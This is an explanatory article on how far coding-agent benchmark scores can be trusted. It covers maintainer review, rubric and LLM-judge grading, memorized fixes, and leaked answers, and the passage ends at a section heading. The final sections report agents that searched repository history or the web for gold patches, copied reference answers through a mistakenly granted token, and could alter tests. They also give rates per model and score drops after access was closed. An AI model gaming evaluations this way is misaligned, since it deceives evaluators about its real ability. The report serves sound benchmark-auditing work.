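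The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of their projects restored to the time of each issue. They knew that the patches had passed a set of tests and that people had written some of the patches, but METR didn't tell them which. It also asked them not to reject a patch for lacking new tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. For each patch, the maintainer either accepted it or requested changes and gave a reason.

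The patches from people were 47 of the original fixes, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Most of the others came close, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. METR attributes part of the shortfall to subjective judgment and uses the human result as a baseline:

adjusted acceptance = raw acceptance / 0.68

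An agent with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%. METR counted any patch that failed the tests as rejected. It found a few false rejections, but correcting for them made little difference.

On average, adjusted acceptance was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the average agent passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks but satisfied a maintainer on 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The maintainers accepted about 40% of the agents' passing patches, compared with 68% of the human ones.

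The adjustment could be wrong in either direction. If some of the human patches fell short of the projects' current standards, dividing by 0.68 overstates the agents' results. If maintainers approved some fixes because they recognized them from their own projects, the baseline is too high and the adjustment too small. The 68% also has a margin of error of about 13 points either way because it is based on only 47 human patches. METR's error estimates leave out this margin, and including it gives a gap of 16 to 30 points.

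The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as verbose code or ignoring the project's conventions, and others for breaking other code or failing to fix the issue. The latter patches are false passes, which better tests could catch, so the 24.2 points don't measure code quality alone. The reasons for rejection also differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Claude models.

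METR found only weak evidence that the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance was widening. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points per year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points per year, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, METR estimated that adjusted acceptance rose faster than test scores.

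The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so it is unclear whether the gap was largest there because the project is stricter or because the reviewer was.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a person. Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by the maintainers. These estimates are rough because few of Verified's tasks take people very long.

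Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas contributors usually revise their patches after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The reviewers also lacked the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request and catch some style errors. The newest model in the study is from 2025, so the 24.2 points can't simply be subtracted from a late-2026 score.

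### Turning a maintainer's standards into a verifier

METR's method needs a maintainer to read every new patch. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, made a benchmark called FrontierCode in which maintainers write down their standards once so that a program can apply them repeatedly. The first version had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each one.

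Some of the criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed any of them. The rest cover qualities such as readability, which affect the score but wouldn't necessarily stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets. If an agent clears the blockers on half of the tasks and earns 90% of the available weight on those, its pass rate is 50% and its score is 45%.

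The benchmark checks the criteria in several ways:

- Hidden tests check behavior, and shell commands run the project's build and style checks.
- The agent's own new tests run on the original code, where they have to fail, because a test that passes before the fix can't show that the fix works.
- A scope check limits which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may change.
- A language model compares the patch with written criteria for code quality.
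- On tasks with many valid solutions, a language model first adapts the tests to the names and wording that the agent chose.

The last method could accept solutions like those that failed pylint-4551 because of a function name. It could also produce false passes if the model's adaptations remove a real requirement.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark that leaves more of the test writing until after the agent has written its patch. In one of its 100 tasks, the agent has to add support for multi-step tasks to an evaluation program. The original developer put the steps in a directory called "steps", but "phases" would have worked just as well. An expert therefore wrote a general recipe for testing the feature, and a validation agent turns it into test scripts that fit the submitted code. A second model reviews the scripts, which then run without a model. Snorkel AI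 repeatedly checks that the reference solution passes this process and an empty one fails.

A request this loose again raises the problem of unstated requirements. Snorkel AI tests an unstated behavior only if the codebase consistently follows a practice that affects how the code works, or if general good practice leaves no defensible alternative. For example, a web service that could return 20 million items has to limit or split its response even if nobody asked for that. FrontierCode similarly requires "thoroughness", such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place.

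Senior SWE-Bench also uses a "taste judge", a language model that compares a patch's quality with that of the surrounding code and the reference solution. To pass, a patch must earn the equivalent of a letter grade above D. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 led, solving 29.1% of tasks to the full standard. On about half of the tasks, no agent had met that standard, although at least one had passed the basic behavior checks on most of them. With more guidance, agents solved all but about five tasks, so few seem to be impossible.

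FrontierCode tests its criteria with lazy or deliberately wrong solutions, which they should reject, and with valid alternatives, which they should accept. Lu and colleagues say in one place that the benchmark has an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, and in another that it has 81% fewer false positives and false negatives than other leading benchmarks. These are different claims, and outsiders can't easily test either because Cognition keeps the tasks private.

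The LOG_WARNING example and METR's baseline also suggest that maintainers may disagree about the same patch. Another maintainer might have called the mixed use of LOG_WARNING untidy but harmless, and the patch would then have lost a few points instead of all of them. To measure how much such disagreement matters, the benchmark's makers could have a second maintainer from the same project review a sample of patches without seeing the criteria, then compare those decisions with the automatic verdicts.

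### FrontierCode scores in late 2026

FrontierCode's standard can be stricter than what projects actually merged. In 80% of the tasks in the second version, released in October 2026, the reference solution differs from the original pull request, partly because reviewers found unhandled edge cases in the merged code. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) also reports 43% more blockers than before, and reference solutions that change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. The table shows how far each model's score fell between the two versions, with every model at its best reasoning setting:

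| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% means that at least 45.5% of its patches cleared every blocker. The share is probably higher, because a patch can clear them all and still lose points for quality. The score doesn't measure how many patches maintainers would accept. It also depends on the number of blockers. If an agent had a 95% chance of meeting each blocker independently, it would clear ten of them 60% of the time and fourteen of them 49% of the time. A model could therefore score lower on version 2.0 without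 writing worse code.

Cognition sells SWE-2, so it is grading its own product. It trained SWE-2 from Kimi K3, according to *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 points on version 2.0, so whatever that training added carried over to the new tasks. SWE-2's fall from third place to sixth on the new version is therefore weak evidence that Cognition had tuned it to the old tasks. The testing company Artificial Analysis now runs FrontierCode 2.0 itself, on 132 tasks with three attempts each, according to its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*. This independently checks the scores, but not whether maintainers would agree with the criteria.

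The September results also include DeepSWE, which grades only behavior. Cognition's older model SWE-1.7 trailed Kimi K3 by 2.2 points on FrontierCode 1.1 and by 30.8 points on DeepSWE. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that SWE-1.7 writes unusually clean code, because the benchmarks differ in tasks as well as grading. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* adds that the models ran in different harnesses.

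### Checking a model that acts as judge

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, gives more detail on how reliable such grading is. Its rubrics consist of yes/no items, averaging 10.5 per question about a codebase and about 17 per test-writing or refactoring task. An answer to a codebase question passes only if it satisfies every item. The other tasks also have items that don't affect the result, along with checks that a program can run.

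For refactoring tasks, the project's tests have to keep passing, and the must-have items cover whether the agent reorganized the code and removed what it replaced. On tests alone, each model would have passed 60% to 80% of the tasks. The share that met the must-have items was roughly 15 to 40 points lower. An agent can keep a program working without doing the refactoring, for example by adding a shared function but leaving the old duplicates in place.

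For test-writing tasks, the benchmark runs the agent's tests on the working code, where they should pass, and then on an empty stub, where they should fail. In one task, GPT-5.4 tested how an email function treats messages it has already processed. The function should do nothing with those messages, so the tests also passed on the stub, which revealed the fault without a judge.

A language model grades the rubric items. To check it, Raghavendra and colleagues collected 200 verdicts from people and compared them with verdicts from three models. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

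κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.88, GPT-5 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.78. The researchers therefore chose Opus 4.5 as the judge. If half of the verdicts should be yes, a kappa of 0.88 corresponds to agreement on 94% of the items.

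That is high for a single item, but a task's result depends on many items. Suppose an answer must pass every must-have item, and the judge is wrong on 6% of items, independently. A perfect answer with ten must-have items would then pass only 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰), while an answer that misses one would pass about 3% of the time. Under this rule, judge errors therefore cause many more false rejections than false passes. There would be fewer false rejections if disagreements cluster on a few ambiguous items, or if the person was sometimes wrong instead of the judge. Agreement on whole tasks would be a better guide to the error in the score.

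When the judge graded 30 answers five times each, it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the items. But a judge can repeat the same mistake, so consistency isn't evidence of accuracy. In a separate comparison, different judge models agreed less well, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.84. Raghavendra and colleagues therefore recommend comparing scores only when the same version of the same model graded them. Artificial Analysis has adjusted the grading of SWE-Atlas's questions, so its results shouldn't be mixed with Scale's.

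The comparison between the judge and human graders used answers from only two models, one of them the judge itself. A single average for agreement could therefore hide differences between models like those Fiedler found with exam answers. The judge also graded newer Claude models, so separate agreement figures for each company's models would help rule out favoritism.

Even perfect agreement would show only that the judge applies the items as people do. Berndt and colleagues point out that researchers still need evidence that rubric scores reflect code quality. One way to get it would be to track the graded patches in real projects and see whether low-scoring ones take longer to modify or lead to more bugs.

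In SWE-Atlas's published scores, from May 2026, GPT-5.4 in Codex passed 43.5% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code passed 41.9%, but each passed all three attempts on only 29.2% of tasks.

### Acceptance rates in real projects

Outside benchmarks, maintainers already decide whether to merge agents' work. Gorinova and colleagues cite AIDev, a dataset of 456,000 agent-written pull requests in 61,000 repositories, where acceptance rates ranged from 35% to 64%. They contrast these rates with headline scores above 70% on Verified.

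The difference between the pass rate and the acceptance rate doesn't measure the benchmark's error, because the two rates cover different work. The pass rate covers every task in a fixed set of changes that projects are known to have wanted, while the acceptance rate covers only the pull requests that someone opened. Developers may discard an agent's bad attempts before anyone else sees them, or have the agent revise its work after a review, and both raise the acceptance rate. In a small project, the person who prompted the agent may also merge the code. But maintainers may reject a correct patch because it duplicates other work or adds a feature they don't want.

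Differences in the kinds of work agents are given could alone produce a range of acceptance rates as wide as AIDev's. Suppose two equally good agents each get 75% of their documentation fixes and 30% of their new features accepted. If documentation makes up three quarters of the first agent's work and a tenth of the second's, their overall acceptance rates will be about 64% and 35%. A correlation between agents' benchmark scores and their acceptance rates would have the same problem, because developers may give harder work to the agents that score better.

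AIDev also records how long reviews took and how complex the code was, which helps separate easy changes from hard ones. Reverted changes and production failures would show whether accepted code caused problems later, but they take time to appear and are hard to trace to a single patch. METR suggests measuring how long agents and people take to finish a patch, including rounds of review. An agent that needs two quick corrections could do well on that measure even if a maintainer would have rejected its first attempt.

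## Solutions learned in training

A patch that passes fair tests and satisfies a strict maintainer can still reveal little about an agent's ability, because the model may have learned the fix in training. SWE-bench takes its tasks from popular public projects, and AI companies train their models on public code. Most of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified date from before 2023, so the training data of almost every later model could include them.

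### What a model may have absorbed

The most common source of learned solutions is the project's own code. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He et al., 2026) explains that companies usually train on recent copies of each repository, because a model that knows only old code suggests outdated functions. A recent copy contains the fix as ordinary, unmarked code. The model also learns where things are in the project, which saves the agent a search. Knowing the project's layout isn't cheating, since a programmer who has worked on Django for years knows it too. This knowledge is useful to anyone who runs an agent on Django, but not to a company whose code the model has never seen.

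Other texts reveal the answer more directly. A pull request contains both the problem and its solution, and the comments below it may include the exact error message that a hidden test requires. Release notes list new options by name. The benchmark's files pair each task's ID with the issue, the gold patch and the tests. Discussion of the benchmark can also leak answers. For example, a model trained on OpenAI's article about the faults in Verified could learn that pylint-4551 needs a function called get_annotation.

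OpenAI first noticed signs that models had learned solutions in training when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which the prompt doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2 noted in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that the code it was given might be from just before then. It supplied the missing name from a vague memory of the release notes, which developers didn't have when they made the change. A model with no memory of Django 4.1 would probably have scored too low because of this fault in the task.

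### Questioning a model about the tasks

To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task in Verified. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. It had up to 15 turns per task, and could change its instructions to the model, its questions and the opening words of the model's reply. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new task information the model had revealed and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself in the strong cases. All three models could reproduce a gold patch or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

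The examples that OpenAI published are not equally strong evidence:

- **GPT-5.2 on django-11451.** The gold patch adds two lines that stop a login if the username or password is missing. Given the ID and part of the issue's title, GPT-5.2 produced both lines, including the condition about the password, which the hint didn't mention. But it put them before the step that looks for a username under another name, such as "email". Placed there, they would reject some valid logins.
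- **Claude Opus 4.5 on astropy-13236.** The model quoted a comment and the code below it word for word. The gold patch deletes those lines, so they were in the project before the fix, and any agent working on the task can read them. This shows memory of the project's code rather than of a solution.
- **Gemini 3 Flash on django-11099.** From the ID alone, the model gave details of the issue and the gold patch. This is the clearest case, because the ID says nothing about the problem. The fix itself replaces an end-of-line symbol in a search pattern with a stricter one, which a capable model could probably work out from the issue.

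A detailed, unprompted match is good evidence that a model has seen the material before, but a failure to recall proves little, because a different question might have produced a match. OpenAI also doesn't report how many tasks each model could recall, and it didn't ask the models the same questions about changes outside the benchmark.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and checked whether its answers contained specific details it hadn't yet been told. They found clear evidence of recall on more than 65% of Verified's tasks for every model tested, and recall of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure includes cases where a model named only the right file or function, which it might have inferred from general knowledge of the project.

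### Naming the faulty file from the issue alone

A comparison group helps separate memory from good guessing. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models each task's issue and the project's name, but none of its code, and asked which file needed changing. They report that the models were right on 60% to 76% of the tasks in Verified, but that none exceeded 53% on 245 similar tasks from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and pandas.

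Some issues mention the right file, so a repeat analysis excluded issues that contained file paths or import statements. The best model, OpenAI's o3, still named the right file for 70% of the remaining Verified tasks and 47% of the tasks from other projects.

In another test, researchers deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured the share of five-token sequences in the answer that also occurred in the real function. Claude 4 Opus reached 34.9% on Verified but 18.2% on newer tasks from the same projects. Finally, they gave models the code just before each fix and asked them to continue it. The models reproduced at least one changed block exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of Verified's tasks. This final test had no comparison group, and some changed blocks are short enough to guess.

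Models might name the file that needs fixing more often on Verified than on a comparison group for reasons other than having learned the solutions in training. OpenAI selected Verified's tasks for clear issues, and a clear issue makes the file easier to guess. Some projects also have more predictable file names than others. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tried to rule out some of these explanations. It paired each of 199 Verified tasks with a bug fix from the same project that isn't in SWE-bench, matching them on date, issue length and size of the change. It dropped every pair in which either issue named the file, which left 100 pairs, and let two models name up to three files per issue.

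GPT-4.1 found a correct file for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the matched ones, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so for 64% and 57%. The 95% intervals for the gaps are −3 to +23 points and −7 to +21 points, respectively, so the results are compatible with no difference or with one as large as Liang and colleagues found. The matched fixes are also public, and the models may have trained on them. A small gap would therefore mean that models have learned the benchmark's tasks about as well as other changes to the same projects, but it wouldn't show that the tasks were absent from their training data.

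*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) tests for memorized solutions without comparison tasks. It states that a model that has memorized a solution will give the same answer in separate sessions, while a model that reasons will give varied ones. This works better for long patches than for short ones, because if a bug has one obvious one-line fix, a competent model will write that line every time, whether or not it has memorized it.

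### Before and after a training cutoff

*TEA-Bench-BR* (2026) describes LiveCodeBench as collecting programming problems that appeared after a model's training cutoff, so the model can't have learned their solutions in training. The problems are dated, so researchers can also compare a model's scores on problems from before and after the cutoff. A sudden fall in scores at the cutoff suggests that the model had seen the older problems.

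But the newer problems may be harder. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, for example, GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of Verified and 17.3% of 110 tasks, all newer than the model, from another benchmark. It would be wrong to attribute the whole 29.5-point gap to memory, because the benchmarks cover different projects and their makers selected the tasks differently.

A second model with a later training cutoff can help separate the effect of exposure to solutions from that of task difficulty. Suppose model A's training data ended in June and model B's in December. A solves 60% of spring tasks and 40% of autumn tasks, while B solves 65% and 60%. Both sets of tasks were public before B's cutoff, so B's 5-point drop probably reflects difficulty. Exposure would then explain about 15 points of A's 20-point drop. This estimate assumes that harder tasks lower both models' scores equally, which may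 not be true if A is the weaker model.

Official cutoffs aren't always reliable either. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek model gave three different months when asked for its cutoff on different occasions.

### Memorization screens in launch reports

AI companies now check for memorization themselves. *Benchmark Contamination*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes Anthropic's check for SWE-bench. A Claude model compares each of the tested model's patches with the gold patch and estimates the probability that the tested model had memorized the solution. Identical code and distinctive comments raise the estimate, but similarities that any competent programmer would have produced don't.

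In a footnote to its launch post for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports that its memorization screens flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual, and that Opus 4.7 kept its lead over Opus 4.6 when those problems were excluded. This supports the claim that Opus 4.7 is the better model, but the footnote doesn't include corrected scores or the number of problems flagged. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI also put an asterisk on GPT-5.5's SWE-bench Pro score in its launch report, citing evidence of memorization.

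Screening finished patches for similarity to the gold patch can miss a model that remembered which file to edit but wrote its own fix. Excluding flagged tasks also tends to lower the score even if memory made no difference, because patches that closely resemble the gold patch usually pass. Suppose a model solves 400 of 500 tasks, and the screen flags 50 of the passing patches. Excluding those 50 tasks lowers the score from 80% to 77.8%, although the model might have solved all 50 without relying on memory.

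In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked for memorized answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, by also running the model without tools. The model scored 86.9% with search tools and 24.0% without tools or extended reasoning. Some of the answers it gave without tools followed long deductions, so Anthropic also looked at the short transcripts alone, in which 15.1% of the answers were correct. It considers this figure a better upper bound on memorization. An equivalent test for code would be harder to design, because a model without access to the repository also lacks information it needs to solve the task honestly.

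### How many points does memory add?

None of these methods directly measures how much training exposure raises a score. Memory raises the score only when the model solves a task it would otherwise have failed. Suppose a model can recall the fixes for 150 of 500 tasks and solves all 150. If it could have solved 130 of them unaided, memory added 20 tasks, or 4 percentage points. If it could have solved only 70, memory added 80 tasks, or 16 percentage points. A test of recall would give the same result in both cases.

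Press (2026), one of the creators of SWE-bench, argues that models don't simply memorize public answers, because scores on benchmarks with public answers start near zero. Claude 2's result supports this, since it scored 4.8% on the original SWE-bench even though the fixes were already public. But the low early scores show only that exposure wasn't enough for those models, and later models may remember more. When Liang and colleagues tested models by having them continue the code before a fix, exact matches rose from 12.1% of tasks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus.

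The BenchChecker method of Wu and colleagues first tests whether a model has trained on a project. It gives the model the beginnings of distinctive code fragments and counts how often the model supplies a rare word that follows. It then checks whether the benchmark's fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. If so, the model has probably read the fix, and BenchChecker flags the task. On three open models whose training data is public, the method separated seen from unseen tasks fairly well.

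For most of the ten leading submissions to Verified in October 2025, it flagged 326 of the 500 tasks. All ten scored lower on the tasks that remained, by 4 to 8 percentage points. However, the remaining tasks were also harder on average. The table shows the results for the top submission, ByteDance's Trae, by the time that a developer would need:

| Developer time | All tasks solved | Unflagged tasks solved |
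|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 169 of 194 (87%) | 48 of 57 (84%) |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 205 of 261 (79%) | 73 of 91 (80%) |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19 of 42 (45%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| Over 4 hours | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 394 of 500 (78.8%) | 130 of 174 (74.7%) |

If the unflagged tasks had the same mix of difficulty as the full benchmark, Trae would have scored about 77.6% on them, and its gap would shrink from 4.1 points to 1.2. Applying the same adjustment to all ten submissions gives gaps of about 1 to 5 points and lowers the average from 6.4 to 3.3.

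Even the adjusted figures could be wrong in either direction. A fix disappears from a project when developers rewrite or correct it, so the unflagged tasks may include more of the faulty merged fixes, whose tests can reject a solution written without seeing the fix. But a model may also have been trained on an unflagged fix through its pull request or the benchmark's files, which BenchChecker doesn't examine. Having read a fix also didn't guarantee success. In 16 of 30 flagged tasks that all ten submissions failed, the agents had edited the wrong part of the code.

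Wu and colleagues also found that the relative drop on unflagged tasks fell from 42.5% for a 2023 model to 5.2% for a 2025 model. Newer models have probably read more about these tasks, but they can also solve more of them without help.

Chen and colleagues kept the tasks but tried to remove familiar cues from them. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it does. Together, these changes lowered four models' scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming alone lowered the scores of three of the four models by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issues had almost no effect. On one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same patch.

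But renaming can remove useful meaning as well as cues to memorized solutions. For example, Django's QuerySet becomes LedgerSuite, which no longer suggests a database query to any reader. To check whether the changes had made the tasks harder in themselves, Chen and colleagues applied them to the 110 newer tasks, and GPT-5.4-mini's score stayed at 17.3%. This is reassuring but not decisive, because the same model had lost about a quarter of its successes on Verified, and a proportional loss on the newer tasks would have been only four or five tasks, which is within the range of chance.

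The 31 almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved give a third estimate. If it needed memory for all of them, memory added 6.2 points to its score on Verified, although it may have guessed some of the missing details. The evidence for the leading agents of 2025 therefore fits an inflation of a few points better than one of 20 or 30. Even a few points is more than the gaps between adjacent agents on the leaderboard. None of these estimates covers the strongest models of late 2026. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, leaving the benchmark's projects out of one model's training data, and compare their scores.

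### Keeping public tasks out of training data

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that benchmark makers put in their files so that AI companies can find and remove those files before training. Adding one doesn't make the tasks less realistic, and a model that can reproduce the string was almost certainly trained on the files. But the string only keeps files out of training if companies filter for it, and someone who copies a task to another website may leave it out. It also can't protect a task taken from GitHub, because the original pull request and every later version of the project lack the string. OpenAI also recommends password-protecting published tasks, but that doesn't protect tasks taken from GitHub either.

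Companies can also search their training data for the benchmark tasks and delete the matches. But to remove a fix completely, they would have to delete every later copy of the code that contains it, which would also remove much of what the model should know about the current version of Django.

Deng and colleagues used licences to deter AI companies from training on SWE-bench Pro. They took its open-source tasks from projects with copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to publish its code on the same terms. Nothing technical prevents companies from training on this code, however, and the choice excludes projects with more permissive licences. OpenAI's probe found recall on Pro's public tasks to be much rarer and milder than on Verified, and no model reproduced a whole gold patch. The licences may have helped, but Pro was also newer, and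 its longer patches are harder to reproduce in full.

### Private and newly written tasks

Scores differ between Pro's public and commercial sets, but so does the kind of code. Comparing the public set with Pro's held-out set would be cleaner because both come from open-source projects, but Deng and colleagues published no scores for the held-out set. A gap between these two sets would reveal exposure to the published benchmark but not to the underlying code, which would affect both sets because their fixes are all on GitHub.

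Private tasks give stronger protection, as long as they stay private. Arjmandi built a set of 256 tasks, 179 of them from four codebases belonging to his company. The other 77 are contest problems published at least 30 days after the latest official cutoff of the models in the study. Before each batch of runs, a program checked that the provider was serving the intended model, because a similar model with a later cutoff would have undermined the control. In a first pass, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 54.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 58.2%. These scores can't be compared directly with scores on Verified, but they show that current agents can solve many tasks whose solutions they are very unlikely to have seen.

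Outsiders can't inspect private tasks. The tests for about 30 of Arjmandi's repository tasks import internal names that a solution must match exactly, the same fault as in pylint-4551. He didn't record which ones, so even he can't work out how much they affect the results. When OpenAI found such faults in Pro's public set, other researchers could check and repair them. Sending a private task to a hosted model also shows the task's prompt and code to the company that runs the model, so secrecy depends on how that company handles the data.

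Outsiders can check even less about companies' internal benchmarks. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)" as an example. OpenAI reported scores of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4 but didn't describe the tasks or how it had vetted them. Ganhotra argues that companies should publish audit results and leakage checks for such benchmarks too.

Rewriting public tasks keeps them open to inspection. *TEA-Bench-BR*, which tests code for medical scoring, includes a probe that keeps the name of a well-known clinical instrument but changes its rules. A model that writes the original rules from memory gets the wrong answer. The change makes the task somewhat less realistic, because a hospital would seldom use a familiar name for different rules, and a programmer might reasonably ask whether the change was a mistake.

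Tasks written from scratch, like those in DeepSWE, have no earlier solutions for a model to memorize, but this protection lasts only until the tasks circulate. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott checked 100 new tasks for overlap with 93 public benchmark datasets, then published 24 and kept 76 private. Outsiders can examine the public tasks for faults, and if later models improve much more on them than on the private ones, exposure to the published tasks is a likely reason.

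## Answers found during the test run

A model that never saw a fix in training can still copy it if the agent can find it with its tools. Benchmark makers usually build a task's environment by downloading the current version of a project's repository and resetting it to the base commit. The reset restores the earlier files, but later commits stay in the repository's history unless someone deletes them. One of those commits is the merged fix, often with a message that describes the bug. VentureBeat reports that SWE-bench Pro's containers came with the full history.

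An agent with internet access can find the pull request that fixed the bug on GitHub, or the corrected code in a later release. If the verifier runs in the same environment as the agent, the agent may be able to change the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on how to reward coding agents, lists searching the repository's history, looking things up online and altering tests among the shortcuts an agent can use to pass.

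Benchmark makers sometimes give agents access to the answers by mistake. *SlackBench* (2026), a benchmark of collaborative projects, gave agents a GitHub access token that also opened the private repository containing the reference answers. In a few runs, agents copied the answers from that repository.

The environment can also reveal that a fix exists. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and began looking for the fix.

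### How often agents searched the history

In a talk on Datacurve's benchmark DeepSWE, Shi (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover the gold patch from a repository's history 25% of the time and Opus 4.7 did so 18% of the time. Google's Gemini models averaged about 1%, and Datacurve found no cases among OpenAI's GPT models. The figures come from Datacurve's own runs and from SWE-bench Pro runs that it examined.

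Shi called these attempts, but VentureBeat describes the audit's "CHEATED" verdicts as cases in which an agent passed by reading the answer. Counting attempts could overstate how often agents copied a fix. For example, if an agent searches the history in 25% of its runs and finds the fix in half of those, it could have copied the fix in at most 12.5% of its runs. As with memorized fixes, it might have solved some of those tasks without the fix.

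The difference between model families may partly reflect how thoroughly they explore projects in general. Shi also found that Claude models explore a project unusually thoroughly, including its history. Jain saw more attempts to find the fix when the prompt told agents to keep working without stopping, so the rates depend on the prompt as well as the model.

### What happened when evaluators closed off the answers

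Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and its own coding model, Composer 2.5, measured the effect on scores. It first had a model review the records of 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, without showing it which runs had passed. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix. In 57% of all runs, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file online, and in 9% it extracted the fix from the stored history.

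Cursor then removed the history and restricted internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one percentage point.

If 63% of Opus 4.8's passes were copied, those passes covered about 55% of the tasks, yet its score fell by only 14.1 points. The model therefore seems to have solved about three quarters of the copied tasks without access to the fix. Dan and colleagues found something similar while repairing SWE-bench Pro. A leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of those after they blocked GitHub.

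An agent that copies the merged fix can pass even an overly strict test, because the fix contains the names that the test expects. Copying can therefore hide faults in SWE-bench Pro's tests. Some of the tasks that agents failed after they lost access to the fixes may have been unfair to begin with, so those failures don't necessarily show a lack of ability. Looking up fixes may also help explain how models passed so many of the benchmark's broken tasks.

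Closing the network could also have made the tasks harder by cutting off access to documentation. The result for Opus 4.6 suggests that this effect was small, at least for that model. But Datacurve found that Opus 4.6 searched the history more often than Opus 4.7 did. The two findings are compatible if Opus 4.6 seldom found the fix, or if it could usually solve the tasks without it.

Jain also reports results for SWE-bench Multilingual, which show how access to answers can distort comparisons:

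| Model and reasoning setting | Standard access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Opus 4.8's apparent improvement over Opus 4.6 shrinks from about 15 points with standard access to about 6 with restricted access. Composer 2.5 drops from third of the six models to last, and Opus 4.6 rises from last to third, although some of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

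Cursor has an interest in these results, since it promotes its private benchmark as an alternative to public ones. However, its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro. Dan and colleagues, who include one of the benchmark's original creators, also found that a similar share of passes depended on the fix.

### The withdrawal by Artificial Analysis

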